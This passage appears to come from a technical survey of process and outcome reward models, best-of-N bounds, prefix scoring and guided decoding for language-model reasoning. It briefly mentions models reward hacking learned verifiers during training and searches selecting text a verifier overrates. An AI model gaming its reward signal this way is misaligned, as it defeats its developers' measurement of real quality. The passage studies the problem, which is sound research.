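These are mainly objections to using step scores in training. Over thousands of updates, a language model's weights can adapt to a verifier's weaknesses. A frozen model's weights cannot, although a search can still select text that the verifier overrates. DeepSeek accepts that step-level verifiers are good at ranking finished answers and can help guide a search, but says the benefit was small compared with the extra computation in large-scale training.

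### What training on checked outcomes achieved

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with two rule-based rewards, one for a correct result and one for the required format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The weight of answer $i$ depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

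If four of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 have the right format, each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The weight applies to the whole answer, including any mistaken steps in a correct one.

The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not taught it to. In one example, it stops in the middle of an equation and goes back over its steps. These behaviors presumably became more common because the answers that contained them were more often correct.

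R1 solved 61.8% of problems from 2024 mathematics contests, writing an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved its score, even though those answers together used more tokens than the average R1 solution. DeepSeek argues that this is because independent samples cannot build on one another.

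A model that finds its own errors leaves less for a separate verifier to do. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, tested this on ProcessBench, the collection of solutions with the first error marked. R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B, another model trained on outcomes, scored 83.7. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, trained specifically to score steps, scored 78.3. Some of the difference may come from the long reasoning that R1 and QwQ write before they judge. R1 was also less accurate on problems it could not solve, where finding errors matters most. By Feng and colleagues' counts, it judged 69% of solutions to those problems correctly, compared with 82% for problems it could solve.

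The same step-level verifier did exactly as well as a majority vote on all three contests tested when it ranked 64 finished answers per problem from each of these two models. When the models ranked their own answers instead, they solved one or two more problems in three of the six comparisons. On one hard problem, however, QwQ approved 55 of its 64 solutions, and only two were correct.

On the 2024 AIME, a better scorer could have improved only slightly on a majority vote. DeepSeek reports that a majority vote raised R1 from 79.8% to 86.7%, and that 64 samples included a correct answer for 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect scorer would have gained only one more problem out of 30. The 2025 AIME left more room for improvement. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a majority vote over 64 answers solved 76.7% of the problems for both models, while the answers included a correct one for 93.3%. The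 step-level verifier gained no problems over the majority vote, though a perfect scorer would have gained five.

### How good best-of-N can be

Best-of-$N$ is block selection with the whole answer as a single block, so the earlier bound on KL divergence reduces to $\log N-(N-1)/N$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. They also showed that the selected answer beats a fresh sample from the reference model at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time. Without ties, each of the $N+1$ samples is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one is best with probability $1/(N+1)$. Four samples give a win rate of 80% for a divergence of at most 0.64, and 64 samples give 98% for at most 3.17.

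The bound can be far too high when answers are either right or wrong. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the reference model gives two answers equal probability and only one is good. The bound grows without limit as $N$ increases, but the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, because further samples change little once the method almost always finds the good answer.

In this right-or-wrong case, best-of-$N$ matches the ideal trade-off between reward and divergence exactly. Suppose each sample is correct with probability $p$ and ties in score are broken at random. Best-of-$N$ then returns a correct answer with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. Selection preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among the correct answers and among the wrong ones, so it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by one factor and of every wrong answer by another, as the ideal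 distribution $\pi^*$ does. With $p=1/2$ and $N=4$, the odds of a correct answer rise from 1 to 1 to 15 to 1, the same as under $\pi^*$ with $\beta\approx0.37$, so no method can be right as often on that prompt with less divergence.

Across prompts the match is looser, because a fixed $N$ corresponds to a different $\beta$ for each value of $p$. For graded rewards, Beirami and colleagues cite a later proof that best-of-$N$ approaches the optimal trade-off asymptotically. All these results measure success by the same score used to select the answer. Hariri and colleagues note from earlier work that, with a learned scorer, true quality can rise and then fall as $N$ grows.

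### When good answers are rare

If each sample has probability $p$ of being a good answer, the model needs $1/p$ samples on average to get a good one. When $p$ is small, $1/p$ samples include a good answer about 63% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about $3/p$ samples.

Suppose a solution has 16 steps, each with a 70% chance of being right if the earlier ones were, and one wrong step ruins it. Only 0.33% of solutions are then correct, so the model has to write about 300 on average to get a correct one. With a perfect step-level verifier, the model could retry each step until it was right. It would then write about 23 steps on average, fewer than in two complete solutions.

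Real verifiers sometimes reject good prefixes. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, cite several studies in which guided search did worse than best-of-$N$ for similar reasons. Their search rule keeps prefixes that score highly and differ from one another, and it improved guided search by 17–35% on average. Training on checked outcomes addresses the problem differently, by raising $p$, and a model that corrects itself can recover from a wrong step.

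### Learning from outcomes alone

One reward for a long solution seems to carry much less information than a label on every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that it need not make learning much harder. (This is a different Jia from the one behind *The Weakest Link Tells It All*.) They start with $n$ solutions, each labelled only with its total reward $R$, and fit a reward for each step so that the sums match the totals:

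$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{\text{solutions}}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2$$

Here $s_h$ is the situation before step $h$, $a_h$ is the step taken, and $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions considered. With probability at least $1-\delta$, using $\hat r$ to predict the average reward of a new model gives an error of at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

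The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, across all situations and steps, of how often the new model takes a step in a situation to how often the model that produced the data did. If $C$ is moderate, a developer can pass the fitted rewards to a learning method designed for step labels, with overhead that grows only polynomially with the number of steps $H$.

A simpler argument would require the data to cover every complete solution the new model might write. Suppose the data come from a model that makes 16 two-way choices at random, and the new model always chooses the first option. The new model's solution is then $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times as likely under the new model as in the data. But if both options always lead to the same next situation, $C$ is only 2.

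Language models benefit less from this difference. If the situation is the exact prefix, different beginnings never lead to the same situation, so $C$ is as large as the ratio for complete solutions. Learning from step labels relies on the same kind of coverage, so its comparison with learning from final-answer labels still holds, but both guarantees may be too weak to be useful. The polynomial increase in data can also be large, since the bound allows for 1,000 times as much data when solutions are ten times as long.

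Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that, when rollouts or a checker are available, the change in value caused by a step can serve as an ideal step reward. In the milk example, the reward is 0.90 − 0.73 = 0.17 for the minus sign and 0.05 − 0.73 = −0.68 for the plus sign. Using the values 0.90 and 0.05 themselves as rewards can produce a worse model.

The theorem is about the number of training examples. It doesn't address how many tokens a frozen model must generate before a good answer appears, which determines whether to search at run time. It also doesn't favour waiting for a finished answer before scoring, since the method produces step scores from outcome labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a scorer trained only on outcomes remained competitive at choosing between unfinished solutions in beam search. A scorer trained on both outcomes and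 steps beat it by 4.9% in the widest search.

### Whether guidance still helps reasoning models

Stronger models seem to gain less from guidance. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), beam search with a step-level verifier raised a Mistral model's accuracy from 42.3% to 51.2%, a Llama model's from 59.2% to 65.4% and a Qwen model's from 71.7% to 75.1%.

Scoring unfinished solutions can still help models that reason at length, however. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents Gambit, a method that runs 256 solutions at once and scores each step with a small network that reads the language model's internal state. At regular intervals, Gambit drops the 16 solutions with the lowest average scores and starts new branches from the 16 with the highest. A vote weighted by the scores picks the final answer. On one hard AIME problem, 6.2% of independent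 samples were correct, compared with 87.5% of continuations from the best-scored unfinished solution.

The table shows the percentage of contest problems solved. "Pruning" uses the same scorer to drop weak solutions but does not replace them. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT tournament.

| Model and test | Majority vote | Pruning | Gambit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, HMMT 2024 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 65.0 |
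| DeepSeek-R1 8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, HMMT 2024 | 55.8 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| Phi-4 14B, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| Phi-4 14B, HMMT 2024 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 58.3 |

Gambit also used 38–68% fewer tokens than the majority vote. The majority vote was unweighted, so some of Gambit's accuracy gain may come from using the scores in the final vote. Branching itself added one to three points over pruning. The method partly supports the case for waiting, because Yang and colleagues found early scores too noisy to trust and allowed branching only after a solution had run for 12,000 tokens, which is longer than R1's average solution to the 2024 contest problems.

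### Tasks without a checkable answer, and the wait for one

Many tasks have no result that a program can check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by AI agents as examples. DeepSeek had to use learned reward models for general helpfulness and safety, and it limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The lack of checkable results weakens the case for scoring only finished answers, but it doesn't show that scoring unfinished text would be better. A complete essay is usually easier for a learned scorer to judge than half of one.

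Even when an answer can be checked, a single reward at the end may teach a model too little. *ProcessThinker* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about videos and found that step rewards from rollouts worked better than outcome rewards alone. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a small mathematics model was 4% more accurate when trained with step rewards learned without any labels than when trained with checked outcomes. But a verifier trained on correct step labels was prone to rapid reward hacking, as DeepSeek had warned.

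Waiting for complete answers also delays the reply. This matters less with a reasoning model, whose users already wait for it to finish reasoning, but sampling many long solutions can still be slow. Yang and colleagues report that generating 512 solutions to a single AIME problem with an 8-billion-parameter model takes several hours on one of Nvidia's latest chips.

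## What a score on unfinished text means

Every design that intervenes before an answer is finished needs a score for unfinished text, but designs differ in what that score is meant to measure. It may predict the final reward or indicate whether the text so far contains a mistake.

### When training leaves the score open

A reward model trained only on complete answers may give a prefix any score at all. To prove this, Rashid and colleagues treat a prefix's score as a running total, where $\rho_j$ is the amount that token $j$ adds:

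$$r(x,y_{1:t})=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\rho_j$$

Training on complete answers constrains only the final total. If an 80-token answer has a reward of 3, the data give one equation with 80 unknowns, the amounts each token adds. A model that adds all 3 at the first token fits the data as well as one that spreads the reward evenly.

In the extreme example, the last token adds the whole reward. In the milk problem, "68 +" and "68 −" would then both score zero, so the odds in favour of the minus sign would stay at 4 to 1, as they were without guidance. The reward has an effect only when a candidate token would end the answer. It can then make that ending more or less likely, but it cannot change what the model has already written.

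The theorem describes what the training loss permits, but a real network may not behave this badly. Rashid and colleagues asked two people which of two partial summaries looked more promising, and compared their choices with those of a reward model trained on complete summaries. The model agreed with people on 80% of pairs when the summaries were complete, but on only 43% to 50% when they were cut to a quarter, half or three quarters of their length. The lower figures are no better than guessing, but there were only about ten pairs at each length.

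Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025; not the Xie behind UniARM) ran a similar test on HH-RLHF conversations in *From Outcomes to Processes*. They cut both replies to the same length and checked whether existing reward models still scored the reply that people had preferred as a whole higher. The models did so 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. Even a perfect scorer would fall short of 100%, because a good and a bad reply can begin alike. When GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judged only the prefixes, the reward models agreed with them more than 65% of the time at every length. Existing reward models' scores on prefixes therefore carry some information about quality, but not much.

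### Letting a prefix inherit its answer's label

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose, called PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes directly. It cuts both answers in a comparison to the same length $i$ and counts the prefix of the preferred answer as preferred:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{w,1:i})-r(x,y_{l,1:i})\big)$$

A good answer may begin worse than a bad one, so some of these labels misjudge the prefix. They still give the score a definite meaning. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, any two prefixes $a$ and $b$ satisfy

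$$\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big)=P_{\text{data}}\big(\text{an answer beginning with }a\text{ beats one beginning with }b\big)$$

The score thus reflects how often answers with a given beginning won their comparisons in the preference data. Rashid and colleagues show in their later FaRMA paper how this can mislead. In their example, the best reply and two poor ones share an opening, and a middling reply opens differently. The best reply beats the middling one in the data, and the middling one beats both poor ones. The shared opening has then won one comparison out of three, so its score is $\log 2$, or 0.69, lower than the other opening's, although only the shared opening leads to the best reply. Whether the low score is reasonable depends on how well the steered model usually finishes the shared opening. The training data cannot settle this, because the frequencies of good and poor endings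 come from whoever wrote the replies.

Rashid and colleagues state their result for prefixes of any two lengths, but their loss compares only prefixes of equal length. Adding a constant to all scores at one length would therefore not change the loss. This doesn't matter in token-level decoding, where all candidates have the same length, but the scores of a short prefix and a long one may not be comparable.

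The steered model also remains inexact. For each length $i$ there is an optimal distribution $\pi_i$ over prefixes of that length, namely the reference model reweighted by $e^{\lambda r}$. Rashid and colleagues prove that their decoder follows a ratio of two of them:

$$\pi_\lambda(y_i\mid x,y_{1:i-1})\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_i(y_{1:i}\mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y_{1:i-1}\mid x)}$$

If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ came from one distribution, the probability of a prefix would equal the sum of the probabilities of its extensions, but it generally does not. Suppose the language model gives A and B equal probability as the first token, their scores are 1 and 0, and $\lambda=1$. Then $\pi_1$ begins with A 73% of the time. After A, the two-token score is 0 or 2 with equal chance, and after B it is always 0, so $\pi_2$ begins with A 81% of the time. The decoder picks its first token according to $\pi_1$ and its second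 according to $\pi_2$, so the text it writes follows neither distribution. A consistent rule would have to sum over all possible continuations, and Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch so that the decoder runs in reasonable time.

The table compares PARGS with other methods on summaries of Reddit posts, HH-RLHF dialogue and general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. It shows the average reward over 100 samples, scored by a separate reward model trained on complete answers. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, trains the language model itself by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

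| Method | Summaries (GPT-2 Large) | Dialogue (Llama 2 7B) | Instructions (Zephyr 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – | – |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS did best on summaries. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to Controlled Decoding's in 75% of comparisons, to ARGS's in 73%, to DPO's in 59% and to PPO's in 56%. On dialogue, only its gain over unguided sampling was statistically significant. Against DPO, it won 27% of GPT-4's dialogue comparisons and tied 14%.

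PARGS's advantage over ARGS on summaries also shrank when Rashid and colleagues repeated the comparison with a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. PARGS scored 1.56, 0.10 more than ARGS, while PPO and DPO both scored above 2. The standard errors were between 0.14 and 0.19. Training on prefixes probably helps, but these experiments do not show that it reliably performs as well as methods that retrain the language model.

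### Accuracy lost in learning to forecast

Controlled Decoding defines its prefix scores clearly from the start, but the scores can still be inaccurate. As a sanity check, Mudgal and colleagues tested their two prefix scorers on complete replies. Both agreed with people only about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training targets.

For a complete reply, the value function equals the reward because nothing is left to forecast. An ideal prefix scorer would therefore have matched the reward model exactly, so the drop of about eight points reflects imperfect learning, not uncertainty about the ending. Since guessing would give 50%, the scorers kept only about three fifths of the reward model's advantage over chance. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy training data. They also call good performance on this test necessary but not sufficient,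 since a scorer could judge complete replies well and unfinished ones badly.

### Requiring prefixes to agree with complete answers

Xie and colleagues try to derive prefix scores from an outcome reward model by demanding consistency. If one complete answer scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes should score at least as high as the other answer's prefix of the same length:

$$r(x,y^{1})\ge r(x,y^{2})\;\Rightarrow\; r(x,y^{1}_{1:t})\ge r(x,y^{2}_{1:t})\quad\text{for every }t$$

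They prove that a search guided by such scores finds the highest-scoring answer, whether it chooses between tokens, chunks or sentences. But the condition is too strong. Suppose the best and worst of three solutions to the milk problem begin "68 −" and the second-best begins "68 +". Because the best solution is better than the second-best, "68 −" must score at least as high as "68 +". Because the second-best is better than the worst, "68 +" must also score at least as high as "68 −". The two prefixes must therefore have equal scores, which gives the search no basis for choosing between them, and the proof doesn't account for such ties.

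In practice, Xie and colleagues only move the scores towards consistency. Their method, SP-PRM, starts from inherited labels, as PARGS does. These labels agreed with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3's judgements of the prefixes less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. SP-PRM therefore checks each pair of prefixes with a second reward model. It discards the pair if that model prefers the prefix of the losing reply, and otherwise gives it the weight

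$$w=\frac{1}{H},\qquad H=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),\qquad p=\sigma(\text{score gap})$$

A score gap of 0.2 gives a weight of about 1.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 5.2, so training relies most on pairs that the second model scores far apart. That model learned from complete answers, so the theorem of Rashid and colleagues guarantees nothing about its prefix scores. The filter works only to the extent that real reward models score prefixes better than the theorem guarantees.

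The table shows how often GPT-4 rated a guided reply at least as good as an unguided one, for HH-RLHF prompts and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Search method | Outcome reward model | Inherited labels only | SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 52.7% | 47.7% | 55.3% |
| Token-level beam search | 59.0% | 57.3% | 61.3% |
| Chunk-level beam search | 66.0% | 62.0% | 70.3% |
| Best of 64 | 70.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% |

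Inherited labels without the filter made all these methods worse. They also led to repetitive text, such as an egg recipe that ended by repeating "stir" and "serve" three times each. This seems to contradict the PARGS results, but PARGS made its clearest gains on summaries and did not significantly beat ARGS on dialogue either.

SP-PRM improved best-of-64 about as much as it improved chunk-level search, even though best-of-64 never scores a prefix. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the additional training in general. On school-level math problems, token-level guidance with the outcome reward model lowered the accuracy of a 3B-parameter Llama model from 61.5% to 55.0%, and SP-PRM only brought it back to 61.0%. With chunk-level search, accuracy was 65.5% with the outcome model and 68.0% with SP-PRM.

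### Right so far, or likely to end right

A score for a reasoning step can measure either whether the text is correct so far or how likely it is to lead to a correct final answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that the term "process reward model" covers both, and uses the first meaning. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the second, defining a step's quality as the probability that the final answer will be correct. Under the definition that Jia and colleagues use, a prefix that contains an error remains wrong however it continues. Its chance of leading to a correct answer, however, can recover as the text continues.

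Suppose a decoder must choose between two beginnings of a solution to a hard problem. One rearranges the equation correctly but into an awkward form, and the other takes a promising approach but contains an arithmetic error. Model A is weak at algebra but checks its work, while Model B is good at algebra but rarely checks its work. The percentages are invented.

| Prefix | Free of mistakes? | Model A finishes correctly | Model B finishes correctly |
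|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward form | Yes | 20% | 60% |
| Arithmetic slip | No | 70% | 5% |

A verifier of correctness scores the awkward form higher for both models. The slip is more likely to lead to success when Model A continues the text, and the awkward form is more likely to when Model B does. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) makes this dependence on the model explicit by defining a prefix's success probability under a particular language model.

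Rashid and colleagues argue that the reference model's weaknesses should not determine the scores, because guidance is supposed to improve that model. This objection matters when a developer wants to reuse the scorer with other models, or when strong guidance will change how the text continues. But a frozen model still has to write the ending, so the awkward form is of little use to Model A if only a model better at algebra could finish from there.

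How accurate a score must be depends on how the decoder uses it. Scores of 0.02 and 0.07 rank Model A's two options in the same order as the true probabilities, 0.2 and 0.7, which is enough for choosing between them. *Know What You Don't Know* also uses scores to decide how many attempts to make, which requires the scores to be accurate probabilities. A 95% chance of at least one correct ending takes 14 attempts when each succeeds 20% of the time, but only 3 when each succeeds 70%.

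### A separate verifier for each question

A decoder can also use both kinds of score. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses one model with an output for each. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) used two verifiers. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM unchanged to score correctness so far, $V$, and retrained the last four layers of a copy to estimate the chance of success, $Q$. The training target for each prefix was the fraction of ten sampled rollouts that reached the right answer.

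A second version used two much smaller networks, trained to read the language model's internal states. For the $V$ labels, GPT-4.1 marked the first wrong step in each solution. Earlier steps were labeled right, that step was labeled wrong, and later steps were left out of training. The $Q$ labels again came from ten rollouts per prefix.

The decoder samples a possible next step and accepts it with probability $(VQ)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the verifiers' scores affect acceptance. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps, giving more weight to higher scores. It generates five solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

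$V$ and $Q$ are multiplied because a solution is right if the current step and the remaining steps are all right. In the derivation, $Q$ therefore covers only what comes after the current step. But the trained $Q$ predicts success from the whole prefix, so a mistake can lower both factors. If $V$ is 0.95 for the awkward form and 0.1 for the slip, the products for Model A are 0.19 and 0.07, so the awkward form scores higher even though Model A would succeed more often from the slip.

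Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on two sets of mathematics problems and on questions about science, common sense and logic. The table shows average accuracy across the five sets.

| Decoding method | $V$ only | $Q$ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 46.0% | 58.7% | 53.6% |
| Beam search with a majority vote | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.8% |
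| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, $\alpha=5$ | 61.0% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, $\alpha=10$ | 61.8% | 62.4% | 63.1% |

A single unguided answer was right 47.9% of the time, compared with 56.2% for a majority vote over 25 answers and 59.4% for a vote weighted by the correctness verifier. Beam search guided only by the correctness of the answer so far was thus worse than no search. The verifier was trained on mathematics, and the search raised accuracy on the mathematics sets but did badly on the others.

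Steps can also be correct without bringing the solution closer to an answer. One problem asked how many consecutive numbers derived from a sequence could be prime. Beam search kept calculating terms of the sequence, up to the twenty-first, and every step it printed scored at least 0.999 for correctness. With a Llama model, beam search generated an average of 42,567 tokens per problem when guided by $V$ and 15,646 when guided by $Q$.

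The chance-of-success verifier also made mistakes. One solution to a coin-flip problem repeated the calculation for the first of three cases in the other two, yet $Q$ rose from 0.85 to 0.90.

In the new method, using both verifiers scored about one percentage point higher than using the better one alone, but in plain beam search $Q$ alone did better than the two together. The strength of the verifiers also mattered. With the two small networks, the method's best average was 56.2%, barely above the 55.5% from a majority vote over 25 answers in the same experiment, though the method generated about a quarter fewer tokens.

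## Whether small scoring errors build up

A slightly inaccurate scorer has more chances to do damage when the decoder uses it 80 times per answer instead of once. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that small errors can build up this way, and they propose a decoding method that avoids the problem by sometimes deleting text it has already generated.

### A small bias at every letter

Their first example is a language model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, under a rule that forbids c. An ideal sampler would choose a and b equally often. The exact score of a prefix without c is the chance that the model finishes without writing one, or 2/3 multiplied by itself once for each remaining letter. Suppose the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in a by a fraction $\varepsilon$. Token-level guidance then picks a with probability

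$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon}$$

instead of 1/2. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 52.4%. After 400 letters, the expected number of a's is 209.5 instead of 200, which is about one standard deviation too many. After 10,000 letters it is 5,238 instead of 5,000, an excess of nearly five standard deviations.

The excess grows in proportion to the length $T$, while random variation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the bias becomes easier to detect as the text gets longer. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the bias by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two samplers assign to the same event. They prove that this distance is at least a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$, until it levels off near its maximum of 1. In this example, it is about 0.37 after 400 letters and 0.98 after 10,000. To keep the distance constant for texts 100 times as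 long, the scorer's error would have to be a tenth as large.

If every score is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth, the distance cannot grow much faster than this. For small $\varepsilon$, each choice adds at most about $2\varepsilon^2$ to the KL divergence from the ideal sampler. Over $T$ choices, the total is at most about $2\varepsilon^2T$, so by Pinsker's inequality the distance is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$.

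Every string the biased sampler produces is still free of c, so a test that checked only for c would not detect the bias. The bias changes how often the sampler produces each acceptable string, which matters when a developer wants varied answers or wants to preserve the reference model's behavior.

Yes-or-no verdicts can do more direct harm. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes rejecting a correct prefix, which can lead to a needless "I don't know", from accepting a faulty one, which can lead to a wrong answer. If a decoder abandons whatever the verifier rejects, a single false rejection loses a correct solution. If each check independently had a 2% chance of false rejection, a correct solution to the milk problem would survive four line-by-line checks 92% of the time, but 80 token-by-token checks only 20% of the time.

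### Checking less often takes more samples

In the letters example, a decoder could instead sample blocks of $M$ letters until it finds one without c. The scorer's bias depends only on the last letter of a prefix, so it affects one letter per block. But a random block avoids c with probability $(2/3)^M$, so finding one takes $(3/2)^M$ attempts on average. The table gives the results for a string of 10,000 letters with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The excess is the surplus of a's at the ends of blocks, measured in standard deviations.

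| Block length | Biased choices | Excess of a's | Attempts per block | Letters written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 76,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 58 | 577,000 |

Checking only the finished string would leave a single biased letter, but even a 100-letter string would take about $4\times10^{17}$ attempts.

This calculation assumes the same error at every check. A real scorer may be less accurate in the middle of a sum than at the end of a line, which would strengthen the case for waiting until the line ends. It may also make most of its errors early, when more of the answer remains to be predicted, in which case skipping later checks would prevent few of them.

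Rohatgi and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with brackets. They trained a small language model to write balanced strings of round and square brackets, then gave it an opening of 16 round brackets, which was unlike most of its training data. The model alone completed it correctly only 2.8% of the time. They then guided the model with a scorer trained on 10,000 completions. At each choice, the decoder sampled several blocks of tokens and picked one with probability proportional to its score. The table shows the percentage of correct 17-token completions by block length, with the same sampling budget for each row.

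| Candidates per choice | 1 token | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 8 tokens | 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43.0 | 33.9 | 25.7 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 52.7 | 49.8 | 45.1 | 37.7 | 19.7 |
| 16 | 55.2 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 35.5 |
| 32 | 54.6 | 59.6 | 64.5 | 69.3 | 58.0 |

With few candidates, checking every token worked best because long blocks rarely turned out well. With 32 candidates, blocks of eight tokens worked best. This is consistent with bias accumulating and good long blocks taking many samples to find, but the table covers only one opening and very short answers.

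The pattern changed when the decoder always took the highest-scoring block. With 32 candidates, accuracy was between 92% and 94% for blocks of one, two or four tokens, 89.9% for eight and 58.4% for sixteen. Frequent checks therefore did not reduce accuracy, but they nearly eliminated variety. Among 3,000 completions, one-token blocks produced only one distinct correct answer, compared with 70 for eight tokens and 130 for sixteen. Controlled Decoding had found that smaller blocks gave worse results, but its comparison also took into account how far the output had moved from the reference model.

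### A scorer that reacts one token late

In the second example, a model writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. The guidance is strong enough that an ideal sampler would write 1 about 73% of the time. The scorer gives each prefix the correct score for the prefix without its last token. Its scores are always within a factor of two of the correct ones, but both candidates for the next token get the same score. Token-level guidance therefore has no effect, and the share of 1s stays at 50% however long the text is.

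In the milk problem, such a scorer would rate "68 +" and "68 −" equally and lower its score for the wrong sign only after the next token. Blocks reduce the problem because a late scorer can assess every token in a block except the last. With blocks of ten in the example, the share of 1s would rise to about 71%. This advantage of longer blocks does not depend on errors building up.

Rohatgi and colleagues also produced this kind of delay by training a scorer. They divided strings of bits into groups of four or five, in which the last bit shows whether the number of 1s before it is odd. A string was acceptable only if that number was even in every group. The scorer soon learned to read the last bit, but took much longer to learn to predict it one bit earlier, when the decoder could still change the result. Between these two stages of training, token-level guidance gets each group right about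 half the time. With ten groups, it would produce an acceptable string about once in 1,000 attempts.

### Letting the decoder delete text

A late score can still show that the previous token was a mistake. VGB, a method proposed by Rohatgi and colleagues, uses this information by letting the decoder go back. It generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum devised in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems.

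Let $\hat W$ be a learned estimate of $W$, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over rollouts, or the chance of success when answers are simply right or wrong. At each move, VGB either adds a token $v$ or deletes the last one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

$$\text{add }v:\;\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{1:t})\,\hat W(x,y_{1:t},v)\qquad\qquad \text{delete }y_t:\;\;\hat W(x,y_{1:t})$$

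In the milk problem, the chance of success was 0.73 after "68", 0.9 after the minus sign and 0.05 after the plus sign. A scorer that is one token late still scores "68 +" at 0.73, but it scores every continuation of "68 +" at 0.05. The weight for deleting is then 0.73 and the total weight for continuing is 0.05, so VGB deletes the plus sign 94% of the time. After "68 −", the weights are 0.73 and 0.9, so VGB deletes the minus sign 45% of the time.

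The method is slow because it often deletes even correct tokens. With exact scores, the weights for deleting and continuing are equal, because the value of a prefix is the average value of its continuations. The walk then moves forwards and backwards equally often, so it needs about $T^2$ moves to cover a distance of $T$.

In return, errors in the prefix scores do not distort the final distribution. Multiplying the weights at each prefix by the prefix's own probability under the reference model doesn't change the walk, since it scales all the options there equally. The link between a prefix and a one-token extension of it then has the same weight in both directions, namely the extension's probability times its score. In the long run, such a walk visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished answer has only one link, with weight

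$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This is the ideal distribution $\pi^*$ up to a constant, and it contains no prefix scores. Wrong prefix scores change how long the walk takes, but not how often it visits one finished answer relative to another.

### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem assumes that the reward for a finished answer is exact and that every prefix score is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value. Under these assumptions, VGB comes close to its long-run distribution in a number of moves proportional to $T^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$, up to logarithmic factors. The walk is then guaranteed about a $1/T$ chance of being at a finished answer rather than partway through one, so the decoder may have to repeat the run about $T$ times. A modification that keeps the walk at finished answers for longer brings the total back to about $T^2$. For a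 400-token answer, that is 160,000 moves before constant factors, compared with 400 for one-way decoding.

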